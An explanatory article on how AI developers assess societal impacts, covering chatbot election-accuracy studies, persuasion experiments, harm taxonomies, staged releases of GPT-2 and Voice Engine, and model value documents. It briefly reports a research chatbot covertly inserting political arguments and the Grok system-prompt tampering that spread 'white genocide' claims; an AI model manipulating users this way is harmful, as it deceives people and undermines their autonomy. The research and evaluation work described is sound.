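# How AI developers assess the societal impacts of their models before and after launch

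## What societal impact assessment means at an AI company

Societal impact assessment means predicting or measuring how an AI system affects groups, institutions and public life, beyond the quality of its answers. Companies that build large AI models do some of this work before they release a model and some afterward. Universities, research institutes and newspapers do it too, mostly from outside and with whatever access the companies allow. There is no agreed way to do it. In *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023), Solaiman, Talat and colleagues proposed a common framework because they could find no official standard for which impacts to evaluate or how.

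### From a chatbot's answer to an election

Suppose a voter in Ohio asks a chatbot whether she can still register by post, and it gives the wrong deadline. The error affects the election only if she believes it and acts on it, and enough other voters do the same to shift turnout, the result or public trust in the count. Researchers know a good deal about the first step, the chatbot's wrong answer, and much less about the later ones.

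Models' answers are the easiest part to study because anyone can collect them. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, asked six models about voting in ten US states, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Most of the questions were ordinary ones about registration, identification or postal voting. In English, 29% of the answers to these were incomplete, outdated or wrong, and 12% were bad enough to mislead a voter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave complete and accurate answers 89% of the time, and Meta's Muse Spark 61%. The average share of complete and accurate answers across all six models fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish. The researchers asked each question only once. They also picked states where the rules were changing or in dispute, so the models would probably do somewhat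 better across the country as a whole.

Other tests of the same kind give very different numbers. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found verifiable errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google AI's in autumn 2025, and in none a few months later. Yet ChatGPT still left declared candidates out of 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. In October 2026, Schaul and Duncan's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (2026) reported a Washington Post test of more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. Nearly half the guides named no congressional district, and 22% of those that did named the wrong one. Whether the error rate is zero, 12% or 22% depends on the question. A chatbot can find a registration deadline on a state web page, but it needs a map to place a street address in a district.

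It is harder to say how many voters see such answers, because survey results differ. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults, 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Schaul and Duncan cite a National Conference on Citizenship survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. Part of the gap may come from wording, since Pew asked only about chatbots and the 2026 elections. Many people also see AI answers without opening a chatbot. States United cites a Pew finding that 60% of adults read the AI summaries above search results.

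Multiplying 8% by 12% would not give a usable estimate of the share of American adults who got a misleading answer. Pew's respondents mostly wanted to know about candidates and issues, or to check facts, whereas the 12% comes from questions about procedure in ten difficult states. People also ask more than one question, and some check the answer elsewhere.

None of these studies looked at what readers believed afterwards, so the useful evidence on that comes from research on persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it as an everyday assistant. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot slipped in arguments against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject fitted. Opinions in that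 group moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). On a yes-or-no question, the shift was about one percentage point, too small to distinguish from no change. Opinions in a second group moved by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points, after a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly.

The difference arose largely because people in the covert group had fewer opportunities to encounter the argument. Four in ten of them never had a conversation in which basic income came up, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen. A voter who asks for a deadline, by contrast, has requested the fact and may have no prior view to defend. The small effect of covert argument is therefore only weak evidence that factual mistakes would have little effect.

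Changing people's opinions does not reliably change what they do either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, some of whom talked to an AI model instructed to win them over to a cause. In the second experiment, these people were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition than people who had chatted about something neutral. But the versions of the AI that changed the most opinions were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between opinions changed and signatures collected was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second, where 1 would be a perfect match.

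With so few versions to compare, the researchers could have missed a modest correlation. They probably would have found a strong one, because the same data showed a correlation of 0.87 between how much people said they had learned and how much their support for the petition changed. The study is still far from showing how people would vote, since signing a petition takes little effort and the researchers paid people for their attention.

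Election turnout, election results and trust in elections are at the far end of the chain. Solaiman and colleagues noted that fewer ready-made evaluations existed for longer-term effects on society, and they suggested repeated surveys to measure trust. But these surveys have no comparison group. An experimenter can give half the participants an altered chatbot, but a whole country gets the same few models at about the same time, along with new candidates, new laws and a new news cycle. Anthropic's (2026) research agenda, published in May, still lists as an open question whether anyone can measure large-scale changes in belief from shared use of AI.

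### Output-level and society-level evidence

Output-level evidence is about the content of a model's answers, such as the share of deadlines it gets wrong. Society-level evidence is about the model's effects on people or institutions, such as a shift in opinion or a fall in turnout.

The distinction follows Solaiman and colleagues, who separate evaluating a base system, meaning a model and its components before they have a particular use, from evaluating the system's effects on people and society. They list seven categories for the base system: bias and stereotypes, cultural values and sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, privacy, financial cost, environmental cost, and the labour of people who label and moderate data. Their five categories for people and society are trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour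 and creativity; and ecosystem and environment. The base-system categories match output-level evidence only loosely, since a model's electricity use, for example, belongs to the base system but does not appear in its answers.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) class measuring bias in a model's outputs, for example, as a base-level evaluation, while linking that bias to systemic discrimination requires a societal one. Researchers at Google DeepMind add a layer between the two in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). They propose evaluating what a system can do, then what happens when people interact with it, and then its impact on society, the economy and the natural environment. Both persuasion experiments belong to the middle layer. They measured changes in people, which makes them society-level evidence in the sense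 used here, but they did not measure changes in institutions.

The difference between a model's behavior and its effect on society matters most when a company reports good news. If a new model refuses twice as many requests for fake polling-place notices as the old one, the model has improved, but the result is weak evidence of how many fake notices circulate, because people who want them can use another model or write them themselves.

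### The assessment cycle and its tools

The work inside a company runs roughly in a loop of choosing which effects to assess, setting standards, testing, launching, monitoring, and revising. The stages overlap in practice, but putting them in order makes it easier to see what each tool is for.

A developer has to choose which effects to assess, and the obvious list can be too short. For example, a developer that tested only election questions would miss most of the ways people use chatbots for politics. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people discuss taxes, courts, public services and war with chatbots as well as elections, and that in 89.5% of political messages, users were seeking information, writing or processing documents.

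Setting standards means defining what a good or bad result looks like. Some standards apply to users. A usage policy, for example, sets the developer's rules on what people may do with its models, and might forbid producing false claims about when or where to vote. Other standards apply to the model or the test. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper led from Microsoft Research, that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind social scientists have long faced. Their framework distinguishes between a broad concept, its precise definition, the instrument that measures it, and the individual measurements.

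The election studies show why the precise definition matters. States United counted an answer as accurate if its factual claims agreed with official sources. De la Fuente and colleagues also marked an answer down if a voter who followed it could miss a required step and have their ballot rejected, so an answer that met the States United standard could still fail theirs.

Pre-launch evaluations are the tests a developer runs before the public can use a model. One method is red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave to find its weaknesses before others do. The loaded questions in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* are a mild example. They contained false or misleading claims about matters such as non-citizen voting and tampering with voter rolls, and no model endorsed such claims more than 4% of the time.

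Tests like these produce more text than people can read, so evaluators often use a grader, an AI model that scores another model's answers against written criteria. De la Fuente and colleagues used a grader to sort every answer to a loaded question into one of nine categories, from a full refutation to an endorsement with a call to action. Their analysts then checked a 5% sample by hand and put the grader's accuracy between 92% and 100%. Readers need a check like this to tell the tested model's errors from the grader's.

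At launch, the developer usually publishes a system card, which reports the model's test results and known risks. A card might include how often the model refused to write fake polling-place notices and how often it wrongly refused a teacher's request for a lesson on electoral fraud. The developer also writes a system prompt, instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally does not see. One line might instruct the model to refer users who ask about polling places to the state's election website.

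A few lines in a system prompt can greatly change how a model behaves. An altered system prompt produced the covert persuasion in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. They also mention an episode from May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt.

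Once a model is in use, developers observe how people use it, how it behaves and what effects follow. Much of this post-deployment monitoring depends on classifiers, automated systems that sort messages or conversations into categories. A company might use one to flag accounts that ask for hundreds of near-identical political comments. Velez and colleagues instead used one to label each mention of basic income as natural or forced. If a closing paragraph contained a forced mention, their software deleted the paragraph before the participant saw it.

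Revision can mean retraining the model, rewriting the system prompt, changing a policy or withdrawing a feature. After the Washington Post brought the findings of its own monitoring to Amazon, the company said it had found the cause of the errors and paused Alexa's ability to make voter guides. Schaul and Duncan report that OpenAI also appeared to change how ChatGPT handled such requests after the newspaper's monitoring.

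### Who does the work

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Societal Impacts team. Anthropic says the team's job is to measure Claude's effect on how people think, work and relate to one another, by studying how they use it at large scale and by conducting interviews. The team is also meant to use what it learns to develop new evaluations, improve products and change Claude's behaviour.

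Anthropic's Societal Impacts team has been part of the Anthropic Institute since the company launched it on 11 March 2026 (Ekpotu, 2026, *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI's Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*). The Institute combined the team with the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what models can do, and Economic Research, which tracks AI's effects on jobs and the wider economy. It began with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark leads it as Head of Public Benefit. Its early hires included a former research director at Google DeepMind and a researcher who had studied AI's social and economic impacts at OpenAI.

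OpenAI divides comparable work among several groups. Its model behaviour staff work on how ChatGPT should respond, including the Model Spec, the company's published statement of how its models should act. Its economic researchers study who uses ChatGPT and for what. Its investigators look for and ban accounts that abuse the models, and publish case reports. Some of these accounts run influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to sway opinion or politics through fake identities, fabricated content or deceptive amplification.

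Google and Microsoft split the work between researchers and security staff. Google DeepMind's researchers wrote the three-layer framework, while Google's threat analysts report on hackers and propagandists who use its Gemini models. At Microsoft, researchers such as Wallach work on measurement, and a separate threat analysis centre has tracked foreign influence operations. Meta's security staff started with social media, reporting on the influence operations they removed from Facebook and Instagram. A team's remit is separate from how much say it has over a launch.

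### Access and conflict of interest

Developers can see things that outsiders cannot, because they can test a model before release, compare versions of it, read its system prompt and study millions of real conversations. Anthropic gives this access as its main argument for having an Institute inside the company.

The obstacles that outside researchers describe support the argument. De la Fuente and colleagues reached five of their six models through developers' APIs, which may lack the system prompts, filters and election safeguards of the consumer apps. Meta offered no comparable API, so analysts typed each question into its chatbot by hand and could not be sure that its memory had cleared between questions. Velez and colleagues had to build a chatbot service and pay people to use it. A developer could run a similar comparison on its existing users, although doing so in secret would raise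 objections about consent.

AI companies earn money from the models they assess. They choose which effects to study, write the tests and decide which results to publish, and an unwelcome finding can delay a product or give critics something to quote. Solaiman and colleagues observed that developers often rely on evaluations built within their own company, citing Meta's tests of its OPT-175B language model as an example. Reuel and colleagues interviewed developers for a survey of what they report, and learned that disclosures about social impact lose priority unless they help adoption or satisfy a legal requirement. These incentives are more likely to leave effects unmeasured or results unpublished than to make the published results false.

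Outside evaluators can also have ties to AI companies. The Washington Post disclosed partnerships with OpenAI and Perplexity, two of the companies whose chatbots it tested, and its owner, Jeff Bezos, is Amazon's executive chairman. But several outside groups can ask the same chatbot the same questions and compare results, which they cannot do with private usage data. Anthropic has run a pilot that gave external researchers some access to aggregate data on how people use Claude, but the researchers could not read the underlying conversations.

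## Choosing which effects to test for before launch

To test whether a model will damage public debate, a developer first has to turn that worry into something observable, such as how often the model will write a convincing fake news story on request. It then has to choose a measure, run the test and decide what score is good enough. Every step leaves something out. A test of fake stories, for example, would miss cases where the model gives an honest user a wrong date. Developers find effects to test for in lists of known harms, past incidents, expert advice, forecasts and their own research plans, and by letting a few people use a model early and watching what happens.

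### Harm taxonomies and past incidents

A harm taxonomy is a sorted list of the ways a technology could hurt people. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind merged several earlier taxonomies into one with six areas.

| Area of harm | Example |
|---|---|
| Representation and toxicity | An image generator draws only Christian churches when a user asks for "a house of worship" |
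| Misinformation | News outlets report an explosion at the Pentagon because of an AI-generated picture |
| Information and safety | A model reproduces private images from its training data |
| Malicious use | Someone makes deepfake images cheaply and in bulk |
| Human autonomy and integrity | A chatbot wins a person's trust and nudges them into unsafe behaviour |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | A company underpays the people who label its data |

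Some of these harms have already happened, and researchers expect others as models improve. The taxonomy is most useful as a checklist, since a team worried about elections might otherwise never ask what its data labellers earn. But for a heading such as "misinformation", a tester still has to work out which false claims matter and who might believe them.

Past incidents can suggest some of the effects to test for. A fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter and caused a brief drop in the US stock market. The developer of an image model could test for this risk by asking the model for photographs of disasters at named government buildings and recording how often it complies. Public logs such as the AI Incident Database collect cases like this.

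An old incident can be a poor guide to a system that works differently. When OpenAI assessed GPT-2, an early text generator, its staff considered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that trolls had taught to post abuse. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) thought users were unlikely to corrupt GPT-2's training data because, unlike Tay, it did not learn from the people who talked to it. They were more concerned about malicious prompts.

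### Which layer developers test

Google DeepMind calls its three layers capability, human interaction and systemic impact, and each takes in more context than the one before. For false information, a capability test counts the model's errors. Whether people believe those errors depends partly on who is using the model and whether the app labels AI-generated content. The effect on trust in the media also depends on conditions outside the model, such as whether people have access to fact-checkers.

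Developers mostly test capability. Weidinger and colleagues gathered every relevant evaluation they knew of up to 10 October 2023 and found few that tested human interaction or systemic impact. Even the coverage of capability had gaps. Three quarters of the evaluations tested text, only four tested audio and none tested video. Of the 83 that dealt with how models represent social groups, 17% covered bias about gender and occupation, and several bias tests looked only at binary gender or skin colour.

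Capability tests are popular partly because engineers can run them repeatedly while they improve a model. Developers on tight deadlines also reuse existing tests, which can be unreliable in a new setting. For example, a classifier trained to detect hate speech in social media exchanges between people may not work well on conversations between a person and a chatbot.

A developer can study the other layers before launch. It can run an experiment with volunteers, as some companies have done on persuasion under their safety frameworks, or look at how a comparable technology affected an industry.

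Weidinger and colleagues give developers the main responsibility for testing capability. They say that application makers are best placed to test human interaction, and that governments and other outside bodies are often best placed to study systemic impact. The largest companies, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own chatbots, so they are application makers too and this division gives them human interaction to test as well as capability.

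Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that most audits still examine a model in isolation or treat the finished application as a black box.

### Microsoft's impact assessment template

Microsoft's procedure starts from the product. During development, a product team fills in the company's Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template, published in June 2022. The team describes the system and lists its intended uses. For each use, it identifies the people the system could affect, including non-users, and the possible benefits and harms. The team also records whether the system is fit for its purpose, what role humans have in running it, which uses the team does not support, and what would happen if the system failed or someone misused it.

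The team must report the system to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI for further review if its answers indicate that the system could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Microsoft calls these "sensitive uses".

A form like this ensures that someone asks the questions while the product can still change. It works best for a product with one job, such as a tool that screens job applications, because the team can name the applicants and imagine what a wrong rejection would do to them. It works less well for a general-purpose chatbot, because no list of its intended uses is complete. The triggers are also better suited to harm to identifiable people than to small harms spread across the public. A model that made millions of people slightly worse informed might set off none of them, unless the team read "human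 rights" broadly. The team also still has to devise the tests.

### Expert consultation and forecasting

Experts can identify a harm before it causes an incident. OpenAI consulted security specialists and policymakers in defence and intelligence about GPT-2, along with activists who worked on disinformation and online abuse. Whom developers consult affects which effects they test for. As Weidinger and colleagues point out, if evaluators overlook a community, no one assesses the effects on that community before launch.

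In October 2021 OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a two-day workshop on how language models might change influence operations. They sent a draft paper to the 30 invited experts for discussion. The resulting report, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry et al., 2023), grouped its predictions by actors, behaviour and content. It predicted that cheaper text would attract more groups to propaganda and help firms that sell it as a service. Campaigns would grow, and propagandists might start using chatbots to persuade people one at a time. Messages would become more persuasive, especially those from writers who did not know their targets' language or culture. They would also be harder to spot, because investigators often find campaigns by looking for copied and pasted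 text.

The report also identified four things a propagandist needs to run an operation: a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the output, and an audience that responds. Before launch, a developer can test whether its model writes usable propaganda, and it can restrict who gets access. Distribution mostly happens on other companies' platforms, and the audience responds later still, so even a forecast this specific gives a developer much less to test at those two stages.

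The prediction about volume has held up. *Generative propaganda* found that a propaganda site with ties to Russia produced more disinformation after it adopted AI tools, while its articles stayed as persuasive as before. The evidence for an effect on reach is weaker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concluded that engagement depended more on factors such as the popularity of the posting accounts than on AI-generated content, although OpenAI could examine only the operations it had caught.

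### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only the smallest of four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. The smallest had 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest had about 1.5 billion. OpenAI released the two middle sizes in May and August and the largest in November, using what it learned from each release to decide about the next.

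In the meantime, OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate movements. It sorted possible abusers by skill, from curious amateurs to programmers who could build a spam tool to well-funded groups such as state-backed hackers. It also gave outside researchers access to GPT-2. A team at Cornell University studied how easily people are fooled by generated disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how terrorists and extremists might use the model. Two other universities worked on bias and on detecting the model's text.

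OpenAI found some discussion on the forums of misusing GPT-2, which Solaiman and colleagues attributed to press coverage of the model's announcement. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little technical understanding. OpenAI saw a few explicit plans but no sign that anyone was writing the code to carry them out. When it released the largest version of the model, it cited "minimal evidence of misuse" as one of its reasons.

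This evidence is decent for amateurs but weak for governments. OpenAI considered state-backed groups the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, but also the hardest to observe, and said it could not devote significant resources to countering them. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

Withholding the model also made increasingly little sense, because students had reproduced GPT-2 and one group had published its version. GPT-2 took some programming skill to use. Solaiman and colleagues warned that an easy public interface could let unskilled people misuse it, but they could not predict when one would appear. Goldstein and colleagues still listed the arrival of easy-to-use tools as an unknown in January 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

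A staged release also fails if the developer loses control of the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stability AI, which at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service. The model's weights, the files needed to run it independently, leaked 12 days later.

### The restricted preview of Voice Engine

OpenAI was more cautious with Voice Engine, a model that can imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. It developed the model in late 2022 and began showing it to senior policymakers the following summer. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that from September 2023 the model powered ChatGPT's spoken voices, which OpenAI made with professional actors. Only a small group of trusted partners could use it to clone other voices.

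OpenAI announced the preview in March 2024 in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* and noted that the risks were especially prominent in an election year. Its partners used the model for translation, teaching and speech aids. In one pilot, doctors used the audio from a video a young patient had made for school to restore her voice after she lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. Partners had to get the original speaker's informed consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. They were not allowed to build tools that let individual users clone voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used the model.

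The preview was better suited to finding good uses than bad ones, because partners who had signed those terms were unlikely to attempt misuse. OpenAI described several good uses but gave no figures on attempted misuse. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had already identified a related weakness in staged release, which is that testers may worry about losing their access if they publish unflattering results. It proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access.

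After the preview, OpenAI said that any widely launched service should verify that speakers were knowingly adding their own voices, and should have a "no-go voice list" to block imitations of prominent people.

More than a year after the announcement, the technology site BGR reported that OpenAI had still not released Voice Engine. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to an OpenAI service called Custom Voices, though still only for "eligible customers". In October 2026, OpenAI's developer documentation still allowed only eligible customers to clone a voice from a recording. The speaker must also record a set sentence of consent, and the two recordings must match, which meets the first of the 2024 conditions. The documentation does not mention a no-go list or specify whether Custom Voices is based on Voice Engine.

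By holding back, OpenAI limited the use of its own model, but other companies were free to move faster, so OpenAI could not decide when society would have to deal with cloned voices. In September 2026, Google began offering developers voice cloning from a 30-second sample, also with a consent check and a watermark, according to *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026).

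### Questions that still lack a test

A company can also draw tests from its research agenda, which gives outsiders some idea of what the company does not yet know how to measure. The agenda Anthropic published for its Institute in May 2026 includes questions about how shared beliefs, writing and ways of solving problems change when much of the population consults the same few models. It also includes questions about how to detect a decline in critical thinking among people who increasingly defer to AI, and how anyone will become an expert if AI takes over the junior work through which people used to learn.

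Some societal effects are hard to test for before launch because they may not be visible in any single answer. Suppose a million applicants ask the same model to improve their cover letters. Each letter may get better, but employers will receive many that sound alike. Before launch, a developer could measure how similar the model's letters are and compare them with those from rival models. The developer could not tell from this whether people would start to think alike, because that also depends on how many of them use the model, for how long, and what else they read.

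Anthropic says the Institute's work will shape the company's decisions, and expects it to inform the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company acting in humanity's long-term interest. But the agenda doesn't specify any result that would delay a launch, and doing so would be difficult before anyone has a way to measure the effect.

### What developers fail to anticipate

All these methods depend on someone thinking of the problem first. Weidinger and colleagues concede that developers can't test for failures they haven't anticipated, especially in general-purpose systems, whose users and uses no one fully knows. They suggest inventing plausible applications and testing the riskiest first. This helps, but developers still have to think of the applications themselves.

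Some failures also happen only when several companies' products work together. Neumann and Singh imagine an employee who tells a workplace support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component retrieves her recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A second, from another company, classifies the situation as a mental health crisis. A language model then writes a therapeutic reply, and her passing complaint ends up in a formal report. Every component might pass its own tests, and the model's developer might never learn that the other components exist.

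A common argument is that developers can use early release and monitoring to find the effects they didn't test for before launch. This is persuasive for effects that appear quickly and where the developer can see them. If thousands of users find an unexpected use for a chatbot, the company's records will contain it, and the company can change the model or withdraw a feature. Early users also do things that no workshop would have predicted.

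The reply is weaker when the developer cannot see how people use its model, as when governments use GPT-2 or someone runs a leaked copy of Stable Diffusion. It is weaker still for slow effects. Weidinger and colleagues cite the link between social media and eating disorders among teenagers, which people suspected long before there was good evidence. To find such an effect, a company would probably have to follow the same people for years, including when they were not using its product.

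## Deciding whose values a model should reflect

A developer needs some view of what is good for people to judge whether a model's effects on society are harmful, and the developer builds a similar view into the model. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether her elderly father should move in with her or go into a care home. The model can recommend one, set out the case for both, ask what the family can afford, or decline to advise. Each reply gives some weight to a child's duty, the daughter's own freedom and her father's wishes. Even a refusal rests on the view that chatbots should stay out of family decisions. The user has not told the model how to weigh these considerations, so it uses its default behaviour, which is what it does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for something else.

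A developer could write down a few broad principles and leave the model to work out the rest. OpenAI (2025) considered this approach in an earlier version of its Model Spec, using the example of how neutral a model should be when a user wants to debate politics. It thought a model could in theory derive the answer from higher principles, but that doing so each time was impractical and would make the model less predictable. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that greater intelligence cannot settle which trade-offs to make between values, though it can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong.

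Arguments about a model's values often mix up whose views it expresses now, who writes its rules, and how the public can change those rules. Researchers can measure the views a model expresses. Who writes the rules depends on who holds power inside the company, and public influence depends on procedure. A company could consult people worldwide about its rules and still train a model that breaks them, or it could write the rules in private and produce a model that most people like.

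### Comparing models with opinion polls

The early studies gave models the questionnaires that pollsters give to people. For *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compiled OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of US adults, and put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer.

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. The researchers used this to measure the probability of each answer, rather than recording only the one the model picked, and treated these probabilities like poll results. They then compared them with the share of Americans who had chosen each answer, and with the shares in 60 demographic groups.

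Most of the questions have answers that run in order, for example from "very worried" to "not worried". The researchers therefore measured how far they would have to move the model's probability along the scale to reproduce the human result. If the public splits 50%, 30% and 20% across three options and the model puts all its probability on the first, matching the public means moving 30% by one step and 20% by two, a distance of 0.7. The largest possible distance on this scale is 2, so the model scores 1 − 0.7/2, or 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match.

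Across all questions, the gap between the models' opinions and those of the US public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Models that had only learned to predict text came closest to the views of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. The versions that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback were closer to the views of liberal, educated and wealthier people. One of them put more than 99% of its probability on approving of Joe Biden's performance as president, though no large group of Americans would approve so uniformly. People over 65 and widowed people were among the groups the models represented worst. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group narrowed the gaps somewhat, but they remained large.

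Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. By default, the Anthropic model they tested gave answers closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When they asked it how someone from China or Russia would answer, its answers moved closer to those of people in that country, but sometimes relied on cultural stereotypes. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not reliably bring the answers closer to those of the language's speakers.

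Developers have long since replaced all these models, so the numbers are out of date. The method has outlasted the models, but researchers have found several faults in it.

### Survey answers and behaviour in use

Some apparent opinions in a model's survey answers are reactions to the layout of the question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found that models tended to favour an option because of its position or its letter. When the researchers shuffled the options to cancel this out, many models' answers were close to random. Such a model can appear to resemble one group more than another merely because that group's answers are more evenly spread across the options.

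Pollsters' questions also force a model to choose from a list of answers. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, using the 62 statements of a popular online political quiz. Models' answers changed when the researchers stopped requiring a listed option, and changed again when the models could reply at length. Rewording a statement could also change the answer. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that a model's apparent closeness to a culture similarly varied with the format of the questions, and that closeness on some issues did not predict closeness on others.

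A developer might learn little about ordinary use from even a stable questionnaire answer, because people usually ask a chatbot to fix a letter, explain a tax or help with a quarrel, and few ask it to rate its agreement with a statement. A model that declines to take a side on family duty in a questionnaire may still consistently advise daughters who are tired from family obligations to put themselves first.

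It is also unclear whether a model should match public opinion. A model that did would sometimes be wrong about whether vaccines cause autism. To match the national split on abortion, it would have to argue for one side with some users and the other side with the rest, more or less at random. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between a model whose answers are distributed like a population's, one that sets out the range of reasonable views in each answer, and one that takes on whatever perspective the user asks for. OpinionQA's main score measures only the first of these, so a model that carefully described every side of a question could score badly.

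### Values in real conversations

Anthropic later tried to measure the values its models express when people use them. For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues sampled 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025. They used the company's automated usage analysis, which reports on many conversations without showing researchers the text. After removing purely factual exchanges and others that called for little judgement, they had 308,210 left.

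A Claude model then read each of these and named the values that seemed to shape the reply. The researchers counted any consideration about what is good or important as a value, so "clarity" qualified as well as "justice". They found 3,307 distinct values and grouped them into five categories: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal. The most common values were helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness.

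These are the values of a good office assistant, and they are little help in predicting whose side a model would take in a moral dispute. Differences between contexts are more revealing. Claude tended to stress healthy boundaries when people asked about relationships, and historical accuracy when they asked about disputed events. The values it expressed were also partly the user's own. It strongly supported the user's values in 28.2% of the conversations, acknowledged them but offered another perspective in 6.6%, and strongly resisted them in 3.0%, mostly when someone wanted something harmful.

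Data from real use is much better evidence of behaviour than a questionnaire, but it is harder to compare across models because each model has different users, while a survey can be the same for all of them. If a newer Claude expressed "creativity" less often, the cause might be that more accountants were using it. A model from the same family as the one under study also assigned the labels, and it could be especially likely to notice values that Anthropic had trained into both. The method also needs real users, so a developer cannot apply it before launch.

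### Who writes the rules

Several companies now publish a behaviour document, a statement of how a model should act. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Amanda Askell, a philosopher on its staff, was the main author, and Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, wrote substantial parts. Other employees, outside experts and several Claude models commented on drafts. Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the company's Model Spec. OpenAI says dozens of people have written parts of it. Staff from across the company approve the final text.

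Anthropic mostly explains its reasons and asks Claude to use judgement, but also gives it a short list of things it must never do. OpenAI relies more on explicit rules and on a chain of command, which ranks instructions by who gave them. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, set out in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, so the model should try to understand what they want and not just follow their words. The other four are avoiding harm, being honest and open, helping people make their own choices, and taking care over the work and the people it affects.

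The Spec changed less than its new headings might suggest. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He found that the chain of command was essentially the same and that the "red lines", OpenAI's highest-level commitments, had not changed. OpenAI did drop sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious, which it classed as style guidance. Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity is not a style. He thought the Spec's contrast with Claude's constitution, which emphasises character, had if anything widened.

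| | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed for everyone | A few absolute limits, such as no help with weapons of mass destruction or an illegitimate seizure of power | "Root" rules, mostly bans on conduct that could lead to serious harm or break the law |
| What a business can change | Many defaults, within Anthropic's policies, but it cannot turn Claude against the users it serves | Anything below OpenAI's own root and system rules |
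| What a user can change | Some defaults, such as asking for blunt feedback or crude language | Most defaults, unless the business has restricted them |
| Contested political questions | Balanced information, and by default no volunteered opinions | An objective approach, unless someone asks the model to take a side |

OpenAI makes some defaults harder to change than others. The rule against swearing is a "guideline" that context can override, so a user who asks the model to talk like a pirate has implicitly allowed it to swear. Truthfulness and objectivity are "user-level" defaults, which give way only to an explicit instruction, because OpenAI thinks that if a user wants a different stance on the facts, the change should be visible. Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that most rules are still adjustable defaults after the October reorganisation.

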